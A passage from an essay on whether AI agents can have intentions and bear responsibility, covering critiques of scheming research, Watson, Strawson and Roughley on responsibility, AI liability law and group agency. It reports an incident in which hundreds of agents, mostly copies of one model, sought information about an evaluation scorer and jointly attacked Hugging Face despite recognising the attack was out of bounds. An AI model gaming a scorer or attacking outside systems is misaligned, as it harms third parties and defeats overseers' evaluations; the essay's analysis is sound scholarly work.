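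*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, warns against attributing human intentions to machines too quickly. It compares research on whether AI systems scheme with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers then reported striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water" and "bird" at the sight of a swan, and described them in the vocabulary of human conversation. Herbert Terrace later reviewed film of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of Nim's signs followed prompts from his teachers. The paper argues that much of the research on scheming likewise relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions and describes behaviour in terms that assume what it should prove.

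Some of this criticism doesn't apply to METR's investigation. Nobody had staged the incident to see whether agents would misbehave, and the records cover hundreds of agents. But the investigation had no control condition, and some agents may have been responding to cues, as Nim did with his teachers. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so some of them may have treated requests from the others as instructions. An agent that follows instructions can still intend to do what it does. The criticism gives more reason to doubt finer distinctions, such as whether an agent joined in out of altruism, than to doubt that most of the agents were after information about the scorer.

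### Whether a system can take responsibility

If the agents intended to get that information, we might ask whether they are responsible for how they got it. They seem to be responsible in one of Watson's two senses but not the other. To attribute conduct to someone is to judge her as someone who adopts ends, and it is fairly natural to call an agent unscrupulous if it recognises that an attack is out of bounds and goes ahead. We would expect it to do similar things elsewhere. But a sceptic can say that it adopted no ends, because its training and instructions supplied them. The functionalist can reply that people get many of their ends from their parents.

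Accountability is harder to make sense of. Each agent stopped existing as a separate process when its run ended, so nobody could later demand an explanation from it, and a sanction would have nothing obvious to take away. Some agents did apologise to the others for raising false alarms. This looks like a primitive form of accountability, though they had learned to apologise from text written by people who meant their apologies. OpenAI switched the model off and restricted access to it. In Strawson's terms, the company took the objective attitude, treating the model as something to manage.

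Roughley's idea of taking personal responsibility is more demanding than either, since he thinks that a person whose decisions conflict loses her grip on her own agency. An AI agent may well run into difficulties if its list of steps contains a contradiction, and a good one will notice the contradiction and fix it. Whether the agent also loses its grip on its own agency depends on whether it has any conception of itself as the one who will act. Its use of the word "I" isn't enough to show that it does.

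### Risky agents without intentions

Much of the law makes liability depend on what somebody intended. If AI systems intend nothing, the people who use them might escape liability for harms that would be crimes or torts if a person had caused them. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin 2024) proposes objective standards, which the law can apply without settling whether AI systems have intentions. The law can presume that an actor intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it can require reasonable care regardless of intent. Ayres and Balkin would apply these standards to the people and companies that design, deploy and use the systems, whom they consider the responsible parties.

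Ayres and Balkin illustrate their proposal with defamation. In the United States, a public figure who sues a newspaper has to show that it knew a story was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. The rule exists so that journalists aren't afraid to write about public affairs. A language model that invents a scandal isn't exercising a freedom that the rule protects, and fear of a lawsuit can't silence it. Ayres and Balkin therefore compare the model to a defective product and ask whether the company took reasonable steps to reduce the risk.

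One difficulty is that reasonable care usually extends only to foreseeable harm. A developer could argue that nobody could have predicted the strange way its system caused an injury. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, replies that excusing the developer on this ground would misallocate responsibility. This seems right at least where the developer knew that its system was unpredictable, just as someone who keeps a tiger can be responsible for its escape without having foreseen which fence it would jump.

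Gervais and Nay (2026) object in *The Phantom Agent* that the law can make use of artificial intentions. They separate whether a system is a legal person from how to attribute its conduct, and propose factors for deciding when courts should treat that conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. The factors draw on experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and developed strategies. Treating the conduct as intentional would give the system no rights, and a company could still be held responsible.

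A functionalist has a reason to distinguish a system that aimed at a harm from one that blundered into it, because the difference affects what the system will do next. If we block the route it took, a system that was aiming at the harm will look for another, and one that blundered will not. A regulator who ignored this difference might repair the wrong thing. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should design AI agents to obey the laws that bind people, and this too requires attention to intention. Fraud, for example, requires an intention to deceive, so a developer who wants an agent to avoid fraud needs some account of what it would be for the agent to have that intention. Ayres and Balkin can accept all this as advice to engineers, since they deny only that a victim's compensation should depend on whether the system intended the harm.

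Lawmakers and courts have so far mostly sided with them, and none of the following decisions or rules depends on what an AI system intended. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to continue her case against Character.AI over the death of her son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. The judge treated the app as a product for several of her claims, and declined at that stage to hold that its output was protected speech. Since January 2026 a California law has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still argue about what was foreseeable. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, but new European rules that make producers liable for defective products, including software, apply from December 2026.

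### Companies and crowds

The law already deals with agents that aren't human beings. Companies make plans, sign contracts and commit crimes, and Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that they can have intentions that aren't just those of their members. Suppose three directors of a heater company have agreed to recall a model if it is faulty and the fault is dangerous.

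| Director | Is it faulty? | Is the fault dangerous? | Should we recall it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote on each question separately, the company will hold that the heater is faulty and the fault is dangerous, but that it shouldn't recall the heater. To avoid contradicting itself, the company can have the directors vote only on the first two questions and accept what follows. It then decides to recall the heater, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't. The company can commit to the recall, arrange the means and refuse contracts that would conflict with it. This is enough for a functionalist to say that the company intends the recall, without supposing that it feels anything.

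A company also seems to meet Roughley's condition, because its directors literally ask what it should do. But they ask on its behalf, which weakens the comparison with AI agents. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes an abstract in which Shruti Rajagopalan observes that for two thousand years nonhuman legal persons, from Roman corporations to Hindu idols and rivers, have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may act without any such officeholder. She concludes that making it a legal person would be neither necessary nor sufficient for holding anyone responsible.

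The agents that attacked Hugging Face were more like a crowd than a company, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account of blame suggests how to think about crowds. They imagine a fishing community that destroys its own stocks. The fish would have gone even if any one fisherman had stayed at home, so each deserves very little blame, and the shares may add up to much less than the whole. If we treat the fishermen as one agent, that agent could have stopped, and is almost fully to blame. Similarly, the attack would have happened without any one of the 700 agents. We have more reason to treat them as one agent than we do the fishermen, since about 95 per cent of them were copies of a single model. But fishermen can agree on a quota and their community can fine anyone who breaks it, whereas only the people who built and ran the agents could be fined for what the agents did.
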